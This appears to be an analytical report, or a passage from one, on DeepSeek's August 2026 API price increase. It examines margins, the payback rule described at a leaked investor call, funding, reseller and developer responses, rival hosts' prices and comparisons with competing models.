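DeepSeek raised the price of Pro's output from 6 yuan at all hours to 27 yuan in peak hours and 13.5 yuan at other times. It could have charged double at peak without earning more per token. If customers use half of their tokens in peak hours, about the proportion in the example with 100 servers, prices of 8 yuan at peak and 4 yuan at other times would have kept the average at 6 yuan. Night users would then have paid a third less than before.

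A shortage could still account for some of the difference. If demand for the new Flash had been so high that the servers were nearly full even at night, DeepSeek would have needed a higher price at all hours to keep demand within its capacity, and a still higher one during the day. The half-price weekends suggest that it had spare capacity at off-peak hours after the increase, but they don't show how full the servers would have been at the old prices.

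DeepSeek's own research is another possible reason. A server that answers customers at night cannot train the next model at the same time, so DeepSeek may want to charge more for those hours than the cost of the electricity, even when customer demand seems low. This incentive would grow with the company's research.

The old prices may also have been too low to cover DeepSeek's costs, or lower than they needed to be to keep its customers. In either case, DeepSeek would have had reason to raise prices at all hours even if it had plenty of chips. Figures for how busy its servers were at night before 17 August, like those it published for one day in February 2025, would help to separate these explanations.

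## DeepSeek's profit margin and need for capital

Before the August increase, DeepSeek's API reportedly brought in about six times what it cost to run. The company as a whole still made a loss because it also paid for research, a free app and a rapidly growing stock of machines.

### The ten-month rule

At an online meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, Liang described how DeepSeek sets its prices. A recording leaked in July, and Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* reproduces a Chinese transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to the transcript, Liang considers a price reasonable if it recovers the cost of newly bought equipment in about ten months. He said all of DeepSeek's API prices followed this rule.

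Suppose a server costs 6 million yuan. To repay that in ten months, it has to bring in 600,000 yuan a month. In the accounts, DeepSeek spreads the cost over the server's working life, which is called depreciation. Over five years, or 60 months, that comes to 100,000 yuan a month. Revenue is therefore six times depreciation, whatever the server costs:

60 months ÷ 10 months = 6

gross margin = (6 − 1) ÷ 6 = 83.3 per cent

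Liang called this a sixfold profit, though strictly the revenue is six times depreciation and the profit five times.

The margin depends on how long the equipment lasts. Liang thought Nvidia's chips could be written off over five years but Huawei's over three at most, because Huawei's chips would soon use too much electricity for the work they did. If the equipment lasts three years, the same payback time gives revenue of 3.6 times depreciation and a margin of 72 per cent.

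The calculation leaves out electricity, data-centre space, maintenance and staff, as well as research, model training and the free app. If electricity and space cost a quarter as much as depreciation, the server in the example would cost 125,000 yuan a month and the margin would be 79 per cent.

The rule also applies only to machines that serve paying customers. Zhang reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, a Wallstreetcn article of 24 September, that DeepSeek used over 70 per cent of its computing power to train new models. If the remaining machines, under 30 per cent of the total, repaid their own cost in ten months, they would need more than 33 months to repay the cost of them all, which is nearly the whole working life of a Huawei chip. Repayment would take even longer because some of the remaining machines serve the free app.

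Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, finds support for Liang's rule in figures DeepSeek published in March 2025. For one day's use of its V3 and R1 models, the company put the cost of renting its chips at $87,072 and its theoretical revenue at $562,027, as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports. Revenue was 6.5 times cost, which is a gross margin of 84.5 per cent. (DeepSeek expressed the profit as 545 per cent of cost.)

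The result closely matches Liang's rule, but this is partly a coincidence, since DeepSeek based one figure on rent and the other on the purchase price. The revenue was also hypothetical, because DeepSeek priced every token at R1's full rate, although it provided many through its free app or at a discount. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) adds that the calculation seemed to leave out research and training. Revenue of $562,027 a day would come to about $205 million a year. DeepSeek's actual revenue for 2025 was about $7 million, according to the investment research site Sacra.

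### Revenue and margin before the increase

The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for January to July 2026, based on two people with knowledge of the company's finances. That is about ten times DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025, so its average monthly revenue rose about 17-fold.

Zhang's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* gives more details from that report, published on 26 August. The API's gross margin for the seven months was 82.9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for OpenAI as a whole in the first quarter. These figures predate the price increase. The API's margin is less than half a percentage point below what Liang's rule implies with a five-year life.

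The average margin of 82.9 per cent over the seven months probably reflects mostly V4's low prices, because most of the revenue seems to have come after April, when DeepSeek released V4 and then cut its prices. In July The Information put DeepSeek's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at $400 million to $500 million. Even the lower figure means about $33 million a month, nearly half of DeepSeek's revenue for all seven months. The margin after April could still have been lower than the average.

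DeepSeek's overall gross margin was much lower, at 44.6 per cent. Zhang reports that nearly all of the company's revenue comes from the API, so the difference gives a rough idea of what the free app costs:

| January to July 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 |
| Direct cost of the API, at a margin of 82.9% | 81 |
| Other direct costs, probably mostly the free app and website | 182 |
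| Gross profit | 212 |
| Research and all other expenses, less other income | 927 |
| Net loss | 715 |

DeepSeek seems to have spent more than twice as much serving free users as serving paying customers. Its net loss, also reported in The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, was smaller than the 935 million yuan it lost in all of 2025.

### Whether DeepSeek had been selling below cost

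In June an unnamed industry insider said that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). That may be roughly right for the prices the article had just quoted, 0.025 and 0.02 yuan, which are for cached input. It cannot be right for the API as a whole if the reported margin is correct, because the API's total direct costs would then have been only 17 per cent of its revenue.

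Wallstreetcn wrote in July that the price war had temporarily pushed the industry close to zero gross margin or into losses. That was probably true of some companies, but TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026) reports that the bank UBS estimated Chinese providers could keep API margins of 20 to 40 per cent. Huxiu's *Rhodium报告：中国模型用户端更便宜、ARR估值更贵，收入规模仍远低于OpenAI与Anthropic* (2026) reports that MiniMax's overall gross margin was 17.9 per cent in the first half of the year.

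DeepSeek's profit margin could be high even if other companies' margins are low. Liang told investors that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's because those companies lacked its software improvements. At a price that gives DeepSeek a margin of 82.9 per cent, a company with five times its costs would have a margin of 14.5 per cent, and one with six times its costs would lose money.

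Liang had made a similar point in 2024 about an earlier price war, in 暗涌's *DeepSeek梁文锋：OpenAI也不是神，不可能一直冲在前面*. He said larger companies with higher costs had matched DeepSeek's prices at a loss, while DeepSeek itself charged slightly above cost. Its principle, he said, was to neither lose money nor make excessive profits. By 2026 he considered a sixfold return reasonable, far more than the slight margin he had described in 2024.

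The vLLM project's measurements, described earlier, allow a rough check on DeepSeek's margin that does not depend on its accounts. A thousand typical requests from those coding sessions would have brought in about $3.35 at V4-Pro's old prices, and vLLM's hardware could process them for about $1.10. That is a margin of 67 per cent, but it assumes some of Nvidia's newest chips running at full capacity. DeepSeek would have lost money on this kind of work only if its costs per token were more than about three times vLLM's.

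The 82.9 per cent figure deserves some caution because it comes from unnamed people and became public while DeepSeek was seeking investors, who like high margins. It also depends on how the company divides the cost of shared servers between the API, the free app and research. Assigning every direct cost to the API, and none to the app, would still leave a margin of about 45 per cent. The true margin could be lower than that if DeepSeek assigned too much of the server cost to research.

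The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek's API prices covered the direct cost of providing access but were too low, at the number of tokens it then sold, to pay for everything else the company did.

### What higher prices do to the margin

At the reported margin, every 100 yuan of API revenue came with 17.1 yuan of direct costs. If usage and unit costs stayed the same, higher prices would have had these effects:

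| | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross profit | Gross margin | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 100 | 17.1 | 82.9 | 82.9% | 10 months |
| Doubled prices | 200 | 17.1 | 182.9 | 91.5% | 5 months |
| August rates, usage spread evenly over the week (2.6 times) | 260 | 17.1 | 242.9 | 93.4% | 3.8 months |
| August rates, all usage at peak (4.2 times) | 420 | 17.1 | 402.9 | 95.9% | 2.4 months |

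When the price doubles, the margin rises by only a few points because it was already high, but gross profit more than doubles. DeepSeek could have lost over half of its usage and still earned as much gross profit, provided its costs fell along with usage.

The August rates do not fit the ten-month rule unless DeepSeek's costs had risen about as much as its prices. Huawei's chips could explain some of such a rise. Liang thought they might cost 50 to 100 per cent more than Nvidia's for the same work, so a service that ran entirely on them might have to charge up to twice as much to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. But Huawei had allotted DeepSeek only 16,000 of its 950-series chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. It seems more likely that DeepSeek had stopped following the rule, at least for a while.

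Liang had told the investors that a much higher markup would be risky because other companies can host open-weight models. Their costs are higher, so they can't compete when DeepSeek earns a sixfold return, he said. But if DeepSeek tried to earn a hundredfold return, a host with twenty times its costs could still undercut it. At 2.6 times the old prices, DeepSeek's return would be nearly sixteenfold.

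He also said that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because demand hardly responded to price at the current level. The first figures after the increase are roughly in line with this. Annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had lost no customers.

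Customers may still have cut back. Sacra puts DeepSeek's annualized revenue at $450 million in July, so revenue had grown 2.2-fold by September. The same usage, spread evenly over the week, would have cost 2.6 times as much under the August rates. Customers must therefore have used fewer tokens or moved work to cheaper hours or models, though the September price cut may also have reduced revenue slightly.

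### Two funding rounds

Until 2026 DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money. In its first outside funding round, it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about $52 billion. The investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com and NetEase, according to Beliūnas. Liang put in 40 per cent of the money, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*.

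In the second round DeepSeek sought another 50 billion yuan, now at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion. It had also hired banks to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai in 2027. The talks overlapped with the price increase:

| Date in 2026 | Funding | API prices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Liang meets the first-round investors | |
| 22 May | | Notice making the Pro discount permanent |
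| 15 June | The Information reports that the first round has closed | |
| Late July | The transcript leaks | |
| 6 August | | Warning of a large increase |
| 13 August | | New rates published |
| 17 August | | New rates take effect |
| 26 August | Report of second-round talks and the 82.9% margin | |
| 24 September | Report that DeepSeek plans to close the round by the end of October | |

Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused the new round and postponed the listing, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. If so, the pause was short, as DeepSeek was negotiating again by 26 August.

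From January to July, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on buying chips and renting servers, which was 23 times its revenue over the same months. It had spent 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. Liang had said in May that API revenue of $1 billion (about 6.7 billion yuan) could cover all of DeepSeek's expenses, including research, but at the pace of those seven months the company would spend nearly 19 billion yuan a year on chips and servers alone.

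### Raising money or rationing machines

The South Korean brokerage KB Securities thought DeepSeek wanted the extra income to pay for computing infrastructure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?* (2026). KB cited a reported plan for a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia. It expected prices to double at most, because other companies could host DeepSeek's open models and charge less. The actual increase was larger than KB forecast, but KB could still be right about the motive.

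A larger problem with KB's explanation is that the added revenue was small compared with DeepSeek's spending and the capital it had already raised. Annualized revenue rose by about 3.7 billion yuan between July and September, and some of that may have come from growing demand. The increase would cover about a fifth of DeepSeek's spending on equipment and rent. The first funding round alone had raised more than 13 times the added revenue, two months before the price warning.

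Higher revenue could have helped more by making the new valuation easier to defend. According to Huxiu, the research firm Rhodium calculated that investors were valuing DeepSeek at about $163 for each dollar of annualized revenue, compared with $34 for OpenAI and $21 for Anthropic. At $1 billion of revenue, the same $74 billion valuation comes to $74 per dollar. The reported valuation did not change between August and September, so investors seem to have got a lower ratio of valuation to revenue. There is no direct evidence that Liang raised prices for this purpose, and he told investors in September that revenue growth was not a priority.

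A shortage of servers would also give DeepSeek a reason to raise prices when its margin was already high, because it would need higher prices to keep demand within capacity. Gross margin doesn't include the value of the research DeepSeek could have done on the same servers.

Liang described a shortage of chips, not money. He told investors that he would gladly spend the whole first round on chips within six months but did not expect to find enough at a reasonable price. He also said that DeepSeek had previously set a model's price high for fear of too much demand, then cut it to a quarter of that level. This was almost certainly V4-Pro in April. If the reduced price repaid the cost of the equipment in ten months, the launch price would have repaid it in about two and a half months, with a margin of about 96 per cent.

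Liang's view of demand weakens this explanation. If customers use nearly as many tokens after the price doubles, a higher price frees few machines but brings in a lot of money. Liang also said at the May meeting that demand, rather than computing power, would limit sales to businesses. But that was before the finished V4-Flash brought a surge in use, and a doubled peak rate can move some work to the evening even if total use hardly falls.

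*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an English adaptation of a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, treats prices as a guide to how a company allocates scarce computing power and where it wants to make its margin. DeepSeek may well have considered both when it raised its prices. In September, with higher revenue and another $7.5 billion in prospect, Liang was still looking for more machines to serve customers. Zhang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek's smaller models ran well on gaming graphics cards, which would leave the better chips free for training.

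## How developers, resellers and other hosts responded

Although Liang later assured investors that DeepSeek had lost no customers, some developers said they were leaving before the new rates had even begun.

### What developers said

On the evening of the announcement, one developer complained to Yicai that DeepSeek was no longer cheap and now cost as much as comparable models. 刘 reports that the developer objected most to the peak rates, saying Pro was no longer good value at those prices. Other users hoped that Huawei's new Ascend chips would soon be available in large numbers so that DeepSeek could cut its prices again, much as it had forecast in April.

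The next day a user of Reddit's DeepSeek forum posted the old and new prices and called the increase for cached input "brutal, especially for Pro". Tabbit's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Reddit Field Report* (2026) summarises the replies. One of the most popular, with 219 points, came from someone who had already moved most work elsewhere and wrote that "DS4 is good but when cheap". This user now relied on stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI to plan and review work, and on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, for the repetitive parts. A second commenter also thought Luna was the better deal. A third suggested Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen but expected them to struggle with slightly harder tasks. Nobody in the thread described their workload or said how much they had been billed, and the new rates would not take effect for another three days.

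Some of the discontent was about the model as well as the price. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek built a Claude Code rival, then quadrupled its prices*, the South China Morning Post found that early users were underwhelmed by the finished Pro's general ability, although it impressed researchers in narrower areas such as cybersecurity.

Other developers readily accepted the new prices. One who had been spending about $5 a month expected to pay $15 and joked about tipping the barista less. Another thought Pro was still cheaper than all its competitors. The Next Web also considered Pro cheap because, even at peak rates, its output cost about a quarter as much as Kimi K3's.

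These are a handful of people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common either view was. The complaints were mostly about Pro, peak hours and cached input, where DeepSeek had raised prices most.

### Ways to bring the bill down

Moving a job from peak to off-peak hours halves its cost, but the saving on a whole bill is smaller because much of the work can't wait. The Beijing team in the earlier example pays $50.45 a day for Pro. If it left a third of its daily work until the evening, it would pay $40.99, or 19 per cent less.

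Companies that track their spending also needed software that could apply two prices to the same token, depending on when it was used. LiteLLM, a program that sends requests to many companies' models and records what they cost, lets developers enter separate rates for certain hours and weekdays. LiteLLM's *Off-Peak Pricing* uses DeepSeek as an example, and its sample weekly schedule matches the hours DeepSeek has used since 23 August. Developers can also set LiteLLM to determine the weekday by Chinese time, as DeepSeek does.

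The sample has off-peak rates for uncached input and output but none for cached input, and LiteLLM uses the standard rate for any price a developer leaves out. If the standard rate is DeepSeek's peak rate, LiteLLM would record an agent's off-peak cached tokens at twice their real price. The guide also describes no rule for public holidays, so recorded costs on a day like 1 October would be too high unless someone changed the schedule by hand.

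Keeping the start of every prompt identical can save much more. Suppose a customer-service chatbot sends the same 5,000 tokens of instructions with each of 100,000 requests a day. If each prompt starts with the current time, all 500 million tokens count as uncached and cost $220 a day on Flash at peak rates. If the time comes after the instructions, nearly all the tokens count as cached and cost about $7. Although the percentage discount for cached input has shrunk, moving the time saves about three times as many dollars as it did before the price increase, when it would have cut the cost from $70 to $1.40.

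Lowering the reasoning effort cut the bill by 72 per cent in the earlier example, but turning reasoning off saved nothing in Artificial Analysis's tests. Developers therefore need to measure the cost of a finished task. 刘 expected them to accept the higher prices only if the new model could do more real work with fewer tokens.

The simplest change for Pro's customers was to send easy work to Flash, which costs a third as much per token at any hour. A customer who moves 70 per cent of Pro's tokens to Flash pays 47 per cent less, provided Flash uses no more tokens for the same work. Flash remains cheaper unless it uses at least three times as many tokens. Moving a job from Pro at peak hours to Flash off-peak cuts its cost per token to a sixth.

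### Why one reseller charged peak rates at all hours

The reseller APIYI had to decide within days how to pass on the new rates. It could charge two rates, as DeepSeek did, or charge either the off-peak or the peak rate at all hours. On 15 August, it chose the peak rate at all hours for both models, according to its announcement, *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026).

Charging two rates would have meant rebuilding APIYI's billing system, which couldn't vary prices by the hour. APIYI also thought that customers who wanted a stable price would dislike paying twice as much for the same job at 10:00 as at 3:00. A single off-peak price would have looked attractive but lost money, because during the hours when most of its customers worked, APIYI would have sold tokens for half of what it paid for them.

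APIYI gave supply as its main reason. When its customers' combined requests reach DeepSeek's limit for one account, APIYI sends the overflow to BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud business, or to Alibaba Cloud. APIYI says both charge it noticeably more than DeepSeek does, so its single price also has to cover these more expensive routes.

APIYI said it took no margin on this, which is hard to check. If its traffic were spread evenly around the clock and all of it went to DeepSeek, APIYI would have paid DeepSeek about 65 cents for every dollar it charged, or about 60 cents once weekends became off-peak. If 80 per cent of the traffic came at peak hours, it would have paid 90 cents. The rest has to cover the overflow and the bonus credit APIYI gives customers who add money to their accounts, and APIYI doesn't say how much either costs.

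A fixed price also removes the incentive DeepSeek wanted to create. APIYI tells its customers not to move batch jobs to the night, because they would save nothing. Any savings from rescheduling would go to APIYI.

Subscriptions hide the increase in a different way. OpenCode, the company behind the coding agent, sells a plan called Go for $10 a month. *OpenCode Go's New Pricing, Explained*, published by LLM Gateway, which has a competing plan, describes how Go changed in August. OpenCode stopped counting requests and began measuring use in dollars, with a monthly allowance of $60, of which subscribers could spend at most $30 on V4-Flash and $15 on V4-Pro.

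If OpenCode counts Flash at DeepSeek's own rates, $30 buys about 350 million tokens of JPMorgan's mix off-peak and 175 million at peak, down from 740 million at the old prices. Subscribers still pay $10 a month but run out sooner.

### What other hosts charged

Before the increase, competition from other hosts of V4's open weights had hardly limited DeepSeek's prices, since DeepSeek was usually the cheapest seller of its own model. tokenmonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compares the prices of 15 V4-Pro hosts for a customer using 150 million input and 30 million output tokens a month. DeepSeek charged $91.35 at its old prices, while the next cheapest host, Baidu, charged $160 and the most expensive, Io Net, charged $833.

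At the new rates, the same month would cost $158 on DeepSeek off-peak and $317 at peak. If the other hosts had kept their prices, DeepSeek would still have been just ahead of Baidu off-peak, but five hosts would have been cheaper at peak. (This comparison leaves out cached input, which was DeepSeek's greatest advantage.)

At least one host kept its Flash price unchanged. Doubleword's 12 August product page, *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731*, lists prices of $0.09 for uncached input and $0.18 for output. Its 25 August documentation page, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, lists the same prices, which don't vary by time of day. Doubleword charges about half as much for requests that can take up to 24 hours.

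After the increase, OpenRouter's page for V4-Flash-0731 also listed one host with prices well below DeepSeek's, and a still cheaper "flex" tier. Alibaba's prices come from *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* (Calloway, 2026), which gives no price for cached input. The last two columns of the table apply each seller's prices to two earlier examples, JPMorgan's mix and the long agent job.

| V4-Flash-0731 | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | JPMorgan's mix | Agent job |
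|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek before 17 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.45 | $0.83 |
| DeepSeek off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.94 | $1.79 |
| DeepSeek peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $1.89 | $3.57 |
| Doubleword, immediate | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.45 | $2.32 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.09 | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Host on OpenRouter | $0.028 | $0.13 | $0.26 | $0.64 | $3.26 |
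| Flex tier on OpenRouter | $0.012 | $0.048 | $0.144 | $0.30 | $1.42 |
| Alibaba before 20 October | – | $0.20 | $0.40 | – | – |
| Alibaba from 20 October | – | $0.44 | $1.32 | – | – |

A customer with JPMorgan's mix could move to Doubleword and pay what DeepSeek had charged before the increase. For the agent job, Doubleword's immediate service was cheaper than DeepSeek at peak but more expensive off-peak, because most of that job is cached input. The 24-hour service would be even cheaper, but an agent can't wait up to a day between steps.

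Open weights did less to hold down the price of Pro. Doubleword charges the same as DeepSeek's peak rates for uncached input and output on the finished Pro, and its prices for results within 24 hours match DeepSeek's off-peak rates. It charges $0.13 for cached input, about three times DeepSeek's peak rate. The agent job on Pro would therefore cost $19.34 with Doubleword's immediate service, compared with $10.91 on DeepSeek at peak. Pro is much larger and harder to host, and when DeepSeek raised its price, hosts could charge more without losing customers to DeepSeek.

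Alibaba may have responded similarly two months later. Calloway cites an automated price tracker showing that Alibaba raised Flash's output price from $0.40 to $1.32 and its uncached input price from $0.20 to $0.44 overnight on 20 October. No other source found attributes the increase to Alibaba. A separate price record offers weak support. It shows Flash-0731's input price on OpenRouter peaking at $0.44 on the same day, but it doesn't name the host.

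Both of Alibaba's new prices equal the peak rates DeepSeek introduced in August. Calloway takes the increase as a sign that companies are no longer willing to subsidise AI, but it seems more likely that Alibaba copied DeepSeek's price list.

Alibaba's earlier prices are hard to reconcile with APIYI's explanation. If Alibaba already charged $0.20 and $0.40 in August, its uncached input and output on Flash cost less than DeepSeek's new rates at every hour. APIYI's overflow could still have been expensive if Alibaba charged a lot for cached input, or if most of the overflow was for Pro or went to BytePlus.

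A low price elsewhere may not last either. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) reports 41 changes in the price of Flash-0731 on OpenRouter in the 88 days from 22 August. The output price fell from $1.32 to $0.133 on 24 October, returned to $1.32 two days later and fell to $0.238 two days after that. By 17 November it was $0.18. The article attributes the changes to DeepSeek, but OpenRouter sells several hosts' versions of the model, so many probably come from promotions or a different host's price appearing at the top of the page.

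### What customers give up by switching

A cheaper host can be faster. On OpenRouter, the seller charging DeepSeek's peak rates, probably DeepSeek itself, generated 47 tokens a second and took 1.29 seconds to begin its reply. The host that charged $0.13 and $0.26 generated 159 tokens a second, began after 0.26 seconds and was available 99.94 per cent of the time. These figures come from a single undated snapshot.

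The cheapest services are less reliably available. The flex tier was available only 80.8 per cent of the time, so a program that uses it needs a backup supplier. Doubleword warns that its immediate service has limited availability, because the company mainly sells batch processing.

Customers who switch to another host mainly lose DeepSeek's low price for cached input. Just before the increase, DeepInfra charged less than DeepSeek for Flash's uncached input ($0.08) and output ($0.18), but its cached input cost $0.016, nearly six times DeepSeek's price. Even after the increase, DeepSeek's peak rate for cached input was lower than Doubleword's price for immediate processing.

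The hit rate can matter even more than the cached price. One company can't use a KV cache stored on another's machines, so when a reseller switches an agent's requests to a new host, that host must process the whole history again. The agent job in the table assumes a hit rate of 98 per cent. If the rate at Doubleword fell below about 80 per cent, the job would cost more there than on DeepSeek at peak, even though Doubleword's uncached input costs a fifth as much.

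A host may also run the model at a different numerical precision, which can change its answers. Doubleword lists two versions of Flash that differ in precision. Developers who switch hosts therefore need to repeat their tests as well as compare prices.

### Use after 17 August

The available usage figures can't show how much demand DeepSeek lost because of the price increase. New models, free trials and a new DeepSeek product all affected use over the same weeks, and the most detailed daily counts begin only on 31 August.

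Those counts come from OpenCode, whose users processed 4.8 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's models that day, a Monday. A week later they processed 3.7 trillion, 23 per cent less, and the number of users fell from 119,000 to 94,000. The drop could be a delayed reaction to the price, but developers may also have been trying other companies' models. Most of the much higher count for 1 August came from free trials, so it is not a fair comparison.

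Four days after the price increase, DeepSeek released an experimental version of Flash that accepts images. Its use reached 488 billion tokens a day on 25 August, according to OpenCode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*. Two weeks later its daily use was a quarter of that, although DeepSeek had not changed its price. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek's total on OpenCode rose from 3.7 trillion tokens to 6.6 trillion in a day and to 12 trillion within a week.

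Public holidays affected use more visibly than hourly pricing did. On Friday 25 September, the first day of the Mid-Autumn holiday, DeepSeek charged off-peak rates all day, but use of its models on OpenCode fell from 9.1 trillion tokens to 6.4 trillion. Customers evidently had less work to do. Many may not have noticed the lower rate, since subscribers pay OpenCode, not DeepSeek.

Pro's usage on OpenCode fits the complaints about its value only loosely. Its daily users fell from 12,000 on 10 September to 9,400 on 3 November, while V4.1-Flash's rose from 32,000 to 180,000, according to OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026). But daily token use on Pro rose from 126 billion to 158 billion. There are no comparable figures from before the price increase, and Pro accounted for less than 1 per cent of all tokens on OpenCode on both dates.

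OpenRouter's figures are also inconclusive. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts DeepSeek's use there at about 3 trillion tokens a day, compared with about 2.1 trillion for the two versions of V4-Flash in the week of the price warning. But Sacra's figure is undated and may include tokens that other hosts processed.

DeepSeek released the first version of DeepSeek Harness, its software for running agents, on 13 August, the day it published the new prices. According to DeepSeek figures that Amplifying reports, by 4 November Harness had 1.54 million daily users on the official API, who used 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about 60 million tokens per user, so even a modest number of new Harness users could have made up for many customers who left over the price.

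## How competing AI companies and investors responded

No competing AI developer is known to have cited DeepSeek's increase as a reason for changing its own models' prices. The companies that openly raised prices because of the increase were resellers of DeepSeek's models, such as CloudBase and APIYI. Other developers raised and lowered prices throughout 2026, so a change that followed DeepSeek's was not necessarily a response to it.

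### Price changes before DeepSeek's warning

Zhipu and Moonshot were already charging more for their best models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised its prices three times in 2026 before DeepSeek's warning. The second increase came with its GLM-5.1 model, which was priced 8 to 17 per cent above older versions. Zhipu's shares rose 16.2 per cent, according to *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year*, although the company also reported that its revenue had more than doubled in 2025.

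The Standard reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July at a blended price of $2.30 per million tokens, a new high for a Chinese model. It lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max at $1.40 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at $0.90. GLM-5.2's list prices blend to exactly $0.90 with Artificial Analysis's weighting, so the other figures probably use that weighting too. On the same basis, V4-Pro cost $0.18 in July, about a thirteenth of K3's price. It costs $0.69 at the new peak rates, which is less than a third of K3's price.

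American companies were cutting the prices of their smaller models. On 30 July, a week before DeepSeek's warning, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent but left the price of its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cut to greater efficiency. Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped lower the cost of serving by 20 per cent, and its experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna, they would cut its costs by about 30 per cent. Luna's price fell much further, so OpenAI must have found other savings, started with a wide margin, or been willing to earn less.

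Competition from China probably contributed to the American companies' price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes customers from Silicon Valley to Europe switching to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and adds that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's low prices may therefore have contributed to the cuts, which came shortly before DeepSeek raised its own prices.

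### Models of similar ability

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of useful work into one score, its Intelligence Index, and calculates the average cost per task. V4-Flash-0731 scored 50 at the end of July and V4-Pro-0813 scored 53 in mid-August. Artificial Analysis updated the index between those results, but the update changed most models' scores by less than a point.

The table compares the two models with their closest rivals. Ranges reflect measurements from different dates that summer. Artificial Analysis measured Flash at the old prices, and the two later figures for Flash are that cost multiplied by 2.1 and 4.2, the usual increases in a Flash bill. Pro's off-peak cost is half its peak cost.

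| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-0731, before 17 August | 50 | $0.03 |
| V4-Flash-0731, off-peak | 50 | about $0.06 |
| V4-Flash-0731, peak | 50 | about $0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after OpenAI's cut | 51–52 | $0.05 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51–53 | $0.32 |
| V4-Pro-0813, off-peak | 53 | about $0.13 |
| V4-Pro-0813, peak | 53 | about $0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86–0.94 |

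The most important rival was OpenAI's Luna, which cost $0.21 a task before OpenAI cut its price, seven times as much as Flash, according to Artificial Analysis. The cut brought Luna down to $0.05, *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports, but Flash was still cheaper. Artificial Analysis attributed much of the remaining gap to DeepSeek's discount on cached input, which was about 98 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at most other companies.

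DeepSeek's increase removed Flash's cost advantage over Luna during peak hours, when Flash costs roughly twice as much per task. Off-peak, the two cost about the same. Flash is slightly more expensive by the rounded figures in the table, but slightly cheaper if its old cost was about 60 per cent below Luna's, as Artificial Analysis described it. Pro at peak costs about five times as much as Luna and scores only a point or so higher. This supports the Reddit commenters who thought Luna was the better deal.

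DeepSeek's models are still cheaper than the others in the table. Even at peak prices, Flash costs about a quarter as much per task as Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which has the same score. Google had already cut its model's cost per task from $0.59 to $0.50 with a new version in July. Pro at peak prices costs less than GLM-5.2 and much less than K3, although K3 is the stronger model.

MiniMax was in a weaker position. Its M3 model has 428 billion parameters, more than Flash, but Willison noted that Artificial Analysis ranked Flash ahead of it. So until 17 August, MiniMax was competing with a higher-ranked model that was also extremely cheap.

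Claude Fable 5 costs far more than DeepSeek's models even at the new rates, but a customer satisfied with Flash would not normally consider it as the alternative, because Anthropic sells it for the hardest work. Fable 5's output costs $50 per million tokens, nearly 13 times as much as Pro's at peak and 38 times as much as Flash's. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI charged the same $10 for input and $50 for output when it released GPT-6 Astra, a direct competitor to Fable 5, in September.

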